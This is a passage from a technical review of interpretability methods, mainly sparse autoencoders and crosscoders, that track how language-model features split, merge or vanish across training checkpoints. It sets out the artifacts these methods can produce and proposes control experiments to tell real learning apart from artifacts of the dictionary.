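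Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models progress from specific tokens to more general concepts, which is the opposite of splitting. Their annotations include apparent exceptions. A latent for regular plural nouns has 99% of its importance at 4 billion tokens and almost none at the end of training, while a latent for plural nouns in technical writing is important only at the end. A narrower latent may have replaced a broader one. But the researchers annotated only the ten most important latents at each checkpoint, and importance for this task does not show which tokens stopped activating one latent and started activating another.

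Like the separate-dictionary studies, the crosscoder results show many token-level latents early in training. Bayazit and colleagues used three random seeds but only one dictionary width. At a different width, the suffix latents might merge earlier or the general plural latent might divide, so the study cannot show how much of the trend toward generality depends on the dictionary.

### A dictionary for the readout weights

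He and colleagues varied the dictionary much more thoroughly, but they studied weights rather than activations. Their method, parameter-trajectory crosscoding, applies a crosscoder to the readout, which has one row of weights per vocabulary token. A token's row at each checkpoint replaces its activation vector in the crosscoder equations, which gives one code per token and one decoder per checkpoint.

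The method needs no text, but it cannot detect every kind of refinement. It could detect a group of animal words dividing into birds and fish, but not list commas separating from other commas, because the comma has the same row of readout weights however it is used.

The researchers fitted 21 of these dictionaries to Pythia models, varying the width, sparsity penalty and random seed. In 20 of them, the main reorganization of the readout fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, and in the other it fell in an overlapping window that starts slightly later. The timing of the overall change therefore depends little on the dictionary's settings.

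The histories of individual latents are not. The table shows how He and colleagues classified the Pythia-1B latents at three dictionary widths with the same sparsity penalty.

| Latents in the dictionary | Strong early, then fading | Sustained | Weak early, then growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 41.4% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| 16,384 | 34.0% | 44.8% | 21.2% |
| 24,576 | 24.1% | 64.4% | 11.4% |

Most of the readout's structure appears to come or go during training when measured with the narrowest dictionary, but to persist when measured with the widest. The sparsity penalty has an even larger effect than width. For Pythia-160M with 8,192 latents, strengthening the penalty sixfold raised the sustained share from under 1% to 83%.

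By contrast, changing the random seed moved the shares by only about one percentage point. Seeds can agree because the chosen width and penalty have a consistent effect, so their agreement does not show that a latent's history comes from the model. The effect of width also varies. Wider dictionaries had more long-lived latents here, while wider activation crosscoders divided the repeated-text concept into more short-lived ones.

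The choice of checkpoints also affects the result. When He and colleagues fitted the dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, the share of Pythia-1B latents that were strong early and then faded fell from 24.1% to 0.02%. In the original dictionary, the share was still 25.4% when they looked only at the curves from step 256 onward, so the drop was not just due to losing the start of each curve. Fitting the earliest checkpoints had changed how the dictionary described the later ones.

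They also tested whether the dictionary works on checkpoints it was not fitted to. They chose eight such checkpoints and built an encoder and decoder for each by interpolating between those of neighboring checkpoints. For Pythia-1B, reconstruction at six of the eight was nearly as good as at fitted checkpoints. The other two are near an anomaly in the model's weights at step 116,000. All eight come from step 10,000 or later, so the test does not cover the early reorganization.

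### Features that seem to be missing

A feature can be present in a model even when its decoder norm for that model is zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways an L1 penalty can make a shared feature appear to belong to only one model. The paper compares base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, but the same loss can have these effects when comparing checkpoints.

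The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 and its feature has strength $\alpha$ at some checkpoint. If other latents do not interfere, the best decoder norm $w$ there minimizes

$$(\alpha - w)^2 + \lambda w,$$

which gives $w = \max(0, \alpha - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the norm is zero until $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2. A feature that grows evenly from 0 to 1 over training would seem not to exist for the first fifth of it. The penalty thus turns a weak feature into a missing one, and the information about it ends up in the reconstruction error.

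The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which different latents reconstruct a feature that is present in both models. If a feature has strength 1 at two checkpoints, one latent that covers both has an L1 penalty of 2. Two latents with identical firing patterns, one for each checkpoint, have the same total penalty. If the crosscoder used two latents, it would show one feature disappearing and another appearing, although nothing had changed.

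Decoupling can also produce a false split. In the comma example, the crosscoder may use the broad latent at the early checkpoint and the four narrow ones at the intermediate checkpoint. One latent then appears to split into four, although the model represents commas as $p$ at both checkpoints. The distinction between uses comes from the late checkpoint, which is also an input to the encoder.

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. They take a latent that seems to exist only in the chat model and find the multiple of its chat-model contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

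$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta\, z(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} \rVert^2.$$

Dividing this by the corresponding value for the chat model gives a ratio close to 0 if the latent is truly specific to the chat model and close to 1 if both models contain it equally. They then repeat the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error, where a feature lost to shrinkage should appear, and on the base model's reconstruction, where a decoupled feature should appear.

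In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents seemed exclusive to the chat model according to their decoder norms, but most failed this test. Some pairs of latents, one apparently exclusive to each model, also pointed in exactly the same direction.

Minder and colleagues had much better results with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs and has no penalty on decoder norms. Two latents for the same feature use two places instead of one, which discourages decoupling. Most of the latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. They then added latents to the base model's activations and measured how much closer this brought its predictions to the chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the half of the latents with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap, and adding the other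 half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by norm did not identify the more useful half.

These results apply most directly to the work of Bayazit and colleagues, whose crosscoders also use an L1 penalty. Two of their OLMo latents respond to regular plural nouns, but one matters only at 4 billion tokens and the other only at 33 billion. The model may have changed how it represents plurals, but decoupling could produce the same pattern.

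The penalty that Ge and colleagues use levels off for strong contributions, so it should shrink strong features less than an L1 penalty does. For weak contributions it behaves much like L1. It also penalizes each checkpoint's contribution separately, so it gives little protection against decoupling. Their probe test suggests that decoupling is not a major problem in the narrowest crosscoder, but it may be more common in wide ones, which have spare latents.

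BatchTopK could make real splits harder to see. In the comma example, each comma has two latents with nonzero codes in the replacement arrangement but only one in the narrow-throughout arrangement. BatchTopK should therefore favor the narrow-throughout arrangement, whose decoder norms show no split even though the model has refined its representation. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an existing one that now fires on different inputs.

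### The pull toward shared latents

A crosscoder can also miss features that are specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) argue in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that the joint reconstruction loss favors shared latents, because a shared latent reduces the error for both models. This is compatible with the findings about L1 crosscoders, since many of their latents can falsely appear exclusive while other features that are truly exclusive have no latent.

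Jiralerspong and Bricken tested several crosscoder designs on artificial activations for two models with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. Every design learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. A crosscoder that trains too briefly may therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

The proposed fix, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves some latents for each model and sets their decoder columns for the other model to exactly zero. In the artificial test, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts it assigned to only one model.

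They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which have different architectures. For each latent that seemed exclusive to one model, they used a separately trained linear map to translate its direction into the other model and checked whether it had a similar effect on that model's output. The reserved latents were more likely to have a different effect, which suggests that more of them were truly exclusive. In the standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had about 11% of their combined decoder norm in Qwen.

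The same pull should affect features that exist for only part of pretraining, because a latent for such a feature reduces the error at fewer checkpoints. The worked example shows how this could hide a split. If only one latent can be active on each comma, a crosscoder must use the same division of commas at all checkpoints. Whether an extra latent is worthwhile depends on the average of $\alpha^2$ across the checkpoints instead of its value at each one.

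Suppose the model starts to distinguish the uses of commas at step 47,000, with $\alpha = 0.8$. It then has the distinction for two thirds of training, but only 8 of the 32 checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used come from this period, so the average of $\alpha^2$ across checkpoints is 0.16. The wide dictionary in the example splits the commas when this average is above 0.04, and the narrow one only when it is above 0.4. A narrow crosscoder would therefore miss a distinction that a separate dictionary of the same width would show from step 47,000 onward. Adding more late checkpoints could reveal the distinction without any change to the model or the width.

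Reserving latents for particular checkpoints might help, but it is harder with 32 checkpoints than with two models. A feature can begin at any checkpoint and last until that checkpoint or any later one, which gives 528 possible periods. If researchers reserved latents for only a few of these, their choice of periods would partly determine when features seemed to appear and disappear.

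## Controls that could tell the two causes apart

When several latents replace one between two checkpoints, a researcher can test the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. The main experiment is to fit dictionaries with different widths and sparsity settings to the same checkpoints and see whether the split appears at a different checkpoint. As in the comma example, wider dictionaries should show a gradually growing distinction earlier, while a large and sudden change in the model should appear at the same checkpoint at every width. Some causes give the same result in this experiment, so further controls are needed to tell them apart.

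### A grid of dictionaries

Pythia-160M is a practical choice because it is small and has many public checkpoints. Suppose the researcher takes one middle layer and 12 checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. With three widths (6,144, 24,576 and 98,304 latents), three TopK settings ($k$ = 32, 64 and 128) and five random seeds, this makes 540 dictionaries. They should all train on the same text for the same number of steps. Training a few of them for twice as many steps would show whether that number is large enough.

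The widths differ by factors of four so that any effect of width is easy to see. If a distinction grows evenly through training, and error falls with width at the rate assumed in the comma example, a split that appears at 80% of training in the narrowest dictionary would appear at about 36% in the middle one and 16% in the widest. The researcher can then add more of Pythia's 154 checkpoints around each of these dates.

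Five seeds are enough to show how much the dates vary, but too few to show that an outcome never happens. Plascencia used 20 seeds for each setting and calculated, at 95% confidence, that an outcome absent from all 20 could still have a true rate of up to 14%. With five seeds, the same calculation gives 45%. The most important cells, such as the widest dictionary just before a split, therefore need more seeds than the rest.

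No published study appears to run this grid on a language model's activations. Ge et al. came closest, with crosscoders of five widths across 32 checkpoints, but they used one sparsity coefficient, did not report retraining any dictionary with a new seed, and compared widths for only one concept. They also fitted ordinary SAEs at each checkpoint, but only to compare reconstruction and sparsity with the crosscoder's. Training those SAEs at other widths and with other seeds would fill in much of the grid. He et al. varied width, penalty and seed across 32 checkpoints, but for readout weights rather than activations.

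### Dating a split

Researchers can choose some families of concepts in advance, such as the uses of a comma, and check which members of each family have their own latent in each dictionary. This is simpler than counting every split, which requires matching thousands of latents and gives a count that depends on the matching rule.

The method Peng and colleagues used to score latents on known categories suits this task, with list commas as one category. It chooses a latent using one set of examples and scores it on another. By luck alone, the best of 98,304 latents will fit the examples used to choose it better than the best of 6,144 will. Scoring on those same examples would therefore make wide dictionaries seem to split earlier than they do.

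A family could count as split once at least two children have their own latents and keep them for three consecutive checkpoints. He and colleagues used a similar three-checkpoint rule to determine when probes could identify a category. If a family never splits in some cells, the researcher should record that result, since dropping those cells would hide some of the clearest evidence that width matters.

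Researchers should also fix these rules before looking at the results, because otherwise they could probably find some threshold at which the dates agree. Plascencia did this and tested the scoring code on cases with known answers, including a pair of nested features whose best dictionary can be calculated.

The dates alone will not identify the cause. If the date moves with width, the cause could be gradual growth or a change in the competition for latents. If the date is the same at every width, the cause could be sudden learning or a sudden change in the shape of the activations, like the one in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The other controls help separate these cases.

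### What each control should show

The table gives the expected result of each control under four explanations, more than one of which can be true at once. "Massive activations" are entries of the activation vector that are far larger than the rest.

| Control | The model learned the distinction at that time | The distinction was already there, and the dictionary gave it more latents | A child latent absorbed the parent | Chance in SAE training |
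|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary width and $k$ | Same date in most cells if the change was large and sudden | Earlier date in wider dictionaries | Weaker or absent with a large enough $k$ | Dates vary between seeds |
| Compare two seeds at one checkpoint | Fewer splits than between checkpoints | Fewer splits than between checkpoints | Fewer splits than between checkpoints | About as many splits |
| Apply the late dictionary to early activations | Child latents do not separate the children | Child latents separate them, perhaps weakly | Child latents separate them | Child latents separate them |
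| Probe for the children among the parent's inputs | Accuracy rises around the split | Accuracy is above chance before the split | Accuracy is above chance before the split | Accuracy is above chance before the split |
| Count inputs where a probe finds the parent but its latent is silent | Count may or may not rise | Count may or may not rise | Count rises on the child's inputs | Count varies between seeds |
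| Rescale activations and remove massive ones | Date stays the same | Date may move | Date may move | Important latents match more often |
| Remove the child's direction from the model | Predictions begin to suffer around the split | Predictions may suffer before the split | Predictions may suffer before the split | Predictions may suffer before the split |
| Delay the distinction in the training data | Split moves with the delay | Split stays put if the model still learns the distinction before it | Split stays put if the model still learns the distinction before it | Some splits appear before the distinction enters |

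Studies of checkpoints have used several of these controls in some form. Stecher et al., Bayazit et al. and He et al. retrained dictionaries with new seeds. Ge et al. trained probes at every checkpoint and rescaled the activations, and Sawmya et al. applied a late dictionary to early checkpoints. Several groups also removed important latents and measured the effect on the model. Nobody seems to have compared dictionaries from two seeds at one checkpoint by the rule used to compare checkpoints, counted silent parent latents through pretraining, or refitted dictionaries at each checkpoint with massive activations excluded.

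### Repeated seeds at one checkpoint

The grid already contains the dictionaries needed for a seed baseline, but the baseline must use the same matching rule as the comparison between checkpoints. If that rule yields 120 splits between steps 10,000 and 80,000, but also yields 90 between two seeds at step 10,000 and 70 between two seeds at step 80,000, then chance would account for roughly 80 of the 120, the average of the two seed counts.

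In the baseline, the order of the two seeds is arbitrary, so splits and merges should be equally common over enough pairs of seeds. If splits clearly outnumber merges between an early and a late checkpoint, the difference must have a systematic cause, although that cause could still be the dictionary.

The comparison between checkpoints should also use different seeds. Two dictionaries that start from the same random weights may end up more alike, so using the same seed across checkpoints would make the seed baseline look too high.

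### Moving dictionaries between checkpoints

Suppose a dictionary for step 80,000 has separate latents for list commas and clause commas. The researcher can freeze it and apply it to activations from step 10,000. If the two latents still fire on the right commas, the model already represented the distinction at that step. If they don't, the model may have lacked the distinction or represented it along other directions.

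Stecher and colleagues showed how much decoder directions can matter by replacing those of the persistent latents in their final Pythia-160M dictionaries with the directions from step 1,000. Prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats, slightly more than when they removed these latents altogether, even though the latents' firing patterns at step 1,000 were already close to their final ones.

Aligning the activations first can help, but the kind of alignment can change the conclusion. He and colleagues found that Pythia-1B at step 1,000 chose the correct verb form 80.0% of the time. Applying the final readout to the same hidden vectors raised accuracy to 92.5%, but rotating that readout to match the early one as closely as possible lowered it to 56.6%. A dictionary could be just as sensitive to alignment, so the test should report results both with and without it. A linear map more flexible than a rotation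 can also amplify a weak distinction until it looks strong.

The reverse test applies the early dictionary to late activations. If the model has added a new direction for each use of the comma, the early dictionary will leave most of each direction in the reconstruction error. A probe trained on that error should then separate the uses at step 80,000 but not at step 10,000. If it separates them at both steps, the model already represented a difference between the uses at step 10,000 that the early dictionary left out. One could also add the late comma latents to the early dictionary and measure whether they reduce its error on early activations, much as Bussmann and Leask did for dictionaries of different sizes.

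### Probes within the parent category

To help date the split, a probe should be trained only on commas, to distinguish list commas from clause commas. The researcher trains one at every checkpoint, using the same examples and holding out some documents for testing. A probe that distinguishes commas from other tokens would not help, because the model can identify commas from the start.

As with other probes, the score needs to be compared with the scores of a probe on the untrained network and a probe given only the surrounding words. He et al. also included a probe given random numbers instead of activations.

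Accuracy can reach its ceiling while the distinction is still growing, so the researcher should also measure the strength of the distinction. In the comma example, the average vectors for two uses are $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ apart when the common direction $p$ has length one, so the researcher can estimate $\alpha$ by dividing the measured distance by $\sqrt{2}$ and by the length of $p$. Sampling noise inflates the measured distance, especially for rare uses. The researcher can split the data in half, compute the difference between the averages in each half, and take the dot product of the two differences, which estimates the squared distance without that bias.

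If $\alpha$ rises sharply when the latent splits, the model probably changed then. If $\alpha$ rises steadily while the date of the split varies with dictionary width, the model refined its representation gradually and the dictionary determined when the latent split. If $\alpha$ is flat, the model probably did not change in this respect, and the split needs another explanation.

The researcher can use a second probe, for the parent category, to repeat Chanin and colleagues' absorption test at each checkpoint. Bussmann and colleagues' version of the test can detect partial absorption because it also includes cases where the parent latent fires too weakly.

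A rise in this count shows that the dictionary has lost a parent that the model still represents. But it does not show that the child is old, because a newly learned child can also absorb its parent. We still need the probe for the children to find out when the model learned the distinction.

### Rescaling and massive activations

Multiplying a checkpoint's activations by two does not change which distinctions the model makes. If a split moves when the researcher refits the dictionary to the rescaled activations, the dictionary's training is responsible. Many studies therefore scale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length before fitting.

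Scaling can also distort the results. In one GPT-2 model, the vectors that encode each token's position are very long at the start of training. When Ge and colleagues scaled this model's checkpoints, latents that already existed in the untrained network looked weak at first and peaked later. This happened because the position vectors accounted for most of the activations' length early in training, so scaling shrank everything else.

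Massive activations, usually defined as entries at least a thousand times larger than the median entry, can cause a similar problem. Their values are often nearly the same for every input. Many occur at the first token or at delimiters such as periods and line breaks, so punctuation is a risky family to use in this experiment.

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked these entries in nine Pythia models. The untrained models had none. In the middle layers, the ratio of the largest entry to the median kept rising until training ended, especially in models with at least 410 million parameters. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. The distortion therefore differs between checkpoints, and whether it grows or shrinks depends on the layer.

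Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single high-variance direction can have a large effect on dictionaries in fully trained models. In a middle layer of Pythia-160M, 93% of the variance lies along one direction. A TopK dictionary can rebuild this component with one latent that points along it, or with several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out. Dictionaries with different seeds learned different combinations. In each of the ten models tested, 38 to 106 latents helped rebuild the component.

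These latents made up only about 1% of those in use, but in the most affected models they included most of the latents whose removal did the most damage. Only 9% of the 50 most important latents for Pythia-160M had a close match in a dictionary trained with another seed. If massive activations build up between two checkpoints, dozens of latents might begin to serve this function, and a researcher could mistake this change for features splitting or disappearing.

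Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the matched share of the 50 most important latents to between 73% and 99.5%. The matched share of the whole dictionary remained between 44% and 68%, so the seed baseline is still necessary.

The researcher would have to find the dominant direction separately at each checkpoint. Early in training there may be no massive activations yet, and the dominant direction may carry ordinary information that the dictionary should keep, so the experiment should also include a version that does not remove it. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler than removing the direction but less reliable. It reduced the direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.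 Another remedy, adding a small L1 penalty to TopK, also made important latents more consistent, but it brings back an incentive for absorption.

### Constant sparsity or constant error

With TopK, the simplest way to compare checkpoints is to keep $k$ the same. But if the model comes to represent more features on each input, the same $k$ becomes more restrictive, and the dictionary may start to absorb parent features. The alternative is to adjust $k$ at each checkpoint so that the dictionary always leaves the same share of the variance unexplained. This allows more active latents when the activations become harder to describe.

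Massive activations can make constant error misleading. If one direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, Delisle and Tan show that

$$\text{error outside that direction} \approx \frac{\text{total error}}{1 - w},$$

where both errors are shares of the corresponding variance. Suppose the researcher keeps the total error at 1%. If $w$ is 0.5 at an early checkpoint, the dictionary misses 2% of everything outside the dominant direction. If $w$ later reaches 0.934, the value for the finished Pythia-160M, it misses about 15%. The target now demands much less accuracy for ordinary features, so a smaller $k$ might meet it, and the result could look like a loss of features or more absorption. The target should therefore apply only to the variance outside the dominant direction.

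Holding the error constant can also hide a change the researcher wants to see. If many weak distinctions grow stronger, the error rises and the researcher raises $k$ to compensate. A broad latent that would have disappeared with a constant $k$ may then remain.

With the grid, the researcher can follow one $k$ across checkpoints or choose, at each checkpoint, the $k$ that gives an error closest to the target. If the split appears at the same point in training either way, a tightening sparsity limit is an unlikely cause. If it appears only when $k$ is constant, the limit probably contributed.

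Peng and colleagues mention a third approach, choosing a $k$ that makes the latents' directions as close to perpendicular as possible. If $k$ is too small, related latents can share a parent's direction. For latents representing words that start with "a" plus another letter, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, but $k$ also doubled. This criterion would be risky for checkpoints if the model's own features became more or less perpendicular during training.

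### Dictionaries that build in a hierarchy

Another option is to use a type of SAE that discourages absorption. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, for this purpose. It contains a series of nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the smallest used the first 2,048 latents, the next used the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

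$$\sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2.$$

Suppose the punctuation latent is in the smallest dictionary, the comma latent is only in a larger one, and their directions $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If the comma latent absorbs the punctuation latent, the full dictionary still reconstructs a comma perfectly, but the smallest one misses both $p$ and $c$, for a squared error of 2. If the punctuation latent still fires on the comma, the smallest dictionary misses only $c$, and its squared error is 1. The nested loss therefore penalizes absorption, while an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error does not.

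In a synthetic test with 20 features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their children were active, while a Matryoshka SAE came close to recovering the true features. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the broad latent intact and also had narrower ones.

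On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same width. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their absorption results rely mainly on first letters and that most of their tests used a single language model.

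Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE builds in the hierarchy more directly. It assigns each child latent a parent and lets the child fire only when its parent does. The latents form several levels, and each level must reconstruct the input together with the levels above it, which encourages the parent's direction to contribute to the child's concept. During training, the method moves unused child latents to parents with a large accumulated error. Tree SAEs matched or outperformed ordinary TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including absorption, and learned more parent-child pairs with related meanings. But the design promotes both conditions that Cao and colleagues use to identify such pairs, so the higher number of pairs is partly a result of the design.

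Either method can also show a hierarchy that the model doesn't have. In a Tree SAE, child features can fire only when their parents do, so nested firing isn't evidence of a hierarchy in the model. The number of children a parent has also depends on its error, which could grow because the activations' norms grew. The parent would then gain children even if the model had learned no new distinctions.

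With a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary may merge separate features. Suppose the model has a comma direction and a question mark direction, each of length one, but no punctuation feature. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 because the space is crowded. If the two marks are equally common and the smallest dictionary has one latent for both, a latent halfway between them leaves an average squared error of 0.45, compared with 0.495 for a latent that represents only one mark. The halfway latent is therefore better, and it fires on both marks as a punctuation latent would. Larger nested dictionaries can then add a separate latent for each mark, so the SAE shows a hierarchy that the model does not have.

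If Peng and colleagues are right about wide ordinary SAEs, a built-in hierarchy may be unnecessary. In the grid, a Matryoshka SAE is most useful as an extra test at a few checkpoints. If the parent latent disappears from ordinary dictionaries but remains in the Matryoshka SAE, absorption is a likely explanation. The children would still compete for a limited number of latents, so the dates at which they appear could still depend on width. Fitting the same design to synthetic data without a hierarchy would show how many false families to expect.

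### Removing the child's direction

If the model has learned to use a distinction, removing it should make the model's predictions worse. Let $u$ be the direction, with length one, from the average clause comma to the average list comma at one checkpoint, and let $\bar{x}$ be the average activation vector for all commas. For every comma, the researcher replaces the activation vector $x$ with

$$x - \big(u \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)u.$$

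This gives all commas the same value along $u$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researcher then runs the remaining layers and measures how much the prediction loss rises for the words that follow.

Changes of the same size along random directions provide a baseline. In a similar comparison, He and colleagues removed eight latents from a reconstruction of Pythia-1B's readout, and accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 90.0% to 48.7%. When they removed matched random latents instead, accuracy was 93.1%.

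If the model learned the distinction at the time of the split, the effect should be near zero before then. If the effect was just as large before the split, the model must have been using the distinction before the dictionary had separate latents for it. But a small early effect does not mean the distinction was absent, since the later layers may not yet have learned to use it, or the model may have carried the same information along other directions.

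*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* gives a reason not to rely on reconstruction error instead. The paper broke down activations from eight checkpoints of each of seven models into components and selected which ones to keep. Rebuilding the activations well typically required 73% of the available components. Preserving the model's predictions required only 6.6%, although the rebuilt activations then missed 96% of the variance. An SAE may therefore assign many latents to differences that hardly affect the output, and a split among those latents would be weak evidence about what the model had learned to do.

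### Changing the training data

The most direct test is to control when the model can learn the distinction. A researcher could train a small model on ordinary text mixed with sentences from an artificial language that has a known hierarchy. For example, an invented word might have two uses that are followed by different words. In one training run, the next word would depend on the use from the start, and in another, only from the halfway point.

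If the split reflects learning, it should come later in the second run. A split between the two uses that appears before the difference enters the data is a false alarm, at least if nothing else in the contexts leads the model to distinguish the uses. The rate of false alarms is also useful because it shows how often the dictionary splits a feature without any refinement in the model.

Both uses should be equally common throughout, so that only their consequences change. Otherwise the effects of hierarchy and rarity would be mixed, as they are in Plascencia's synthetic data.

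He and colleagues have shown that dictionaries can detect a deliberate change to training. They trained small models with different learning rates for the readout, then fitted dictionaries with the same width and sparsity penalty to 16 checkpoints of each model. The latents typically peaked at step 128 when the readout's learning rate was a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 when it was normal, and at step 32 when it was four times the normal rate. Halving the learning-rate warmup period made no difference. This experiment changed the speed of learning rather than the time when a particular distinction became available, but a test of splitting could use the same design.

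The mixture with ordinary text is important because a purely artificial language might have fewer features than the dictionary has latents. The dictionary would then have latents to spare and might show every distinction as soon as the model learned it. Changing the data midway could also temporarily disturb the whole model and rearrange the dictionary for reasons unrelated to the new distinction. A third run could test for this by introducing a different distinction at the same step. If the invented word's latent splits in that run too, the disturbance is the more likely cause.
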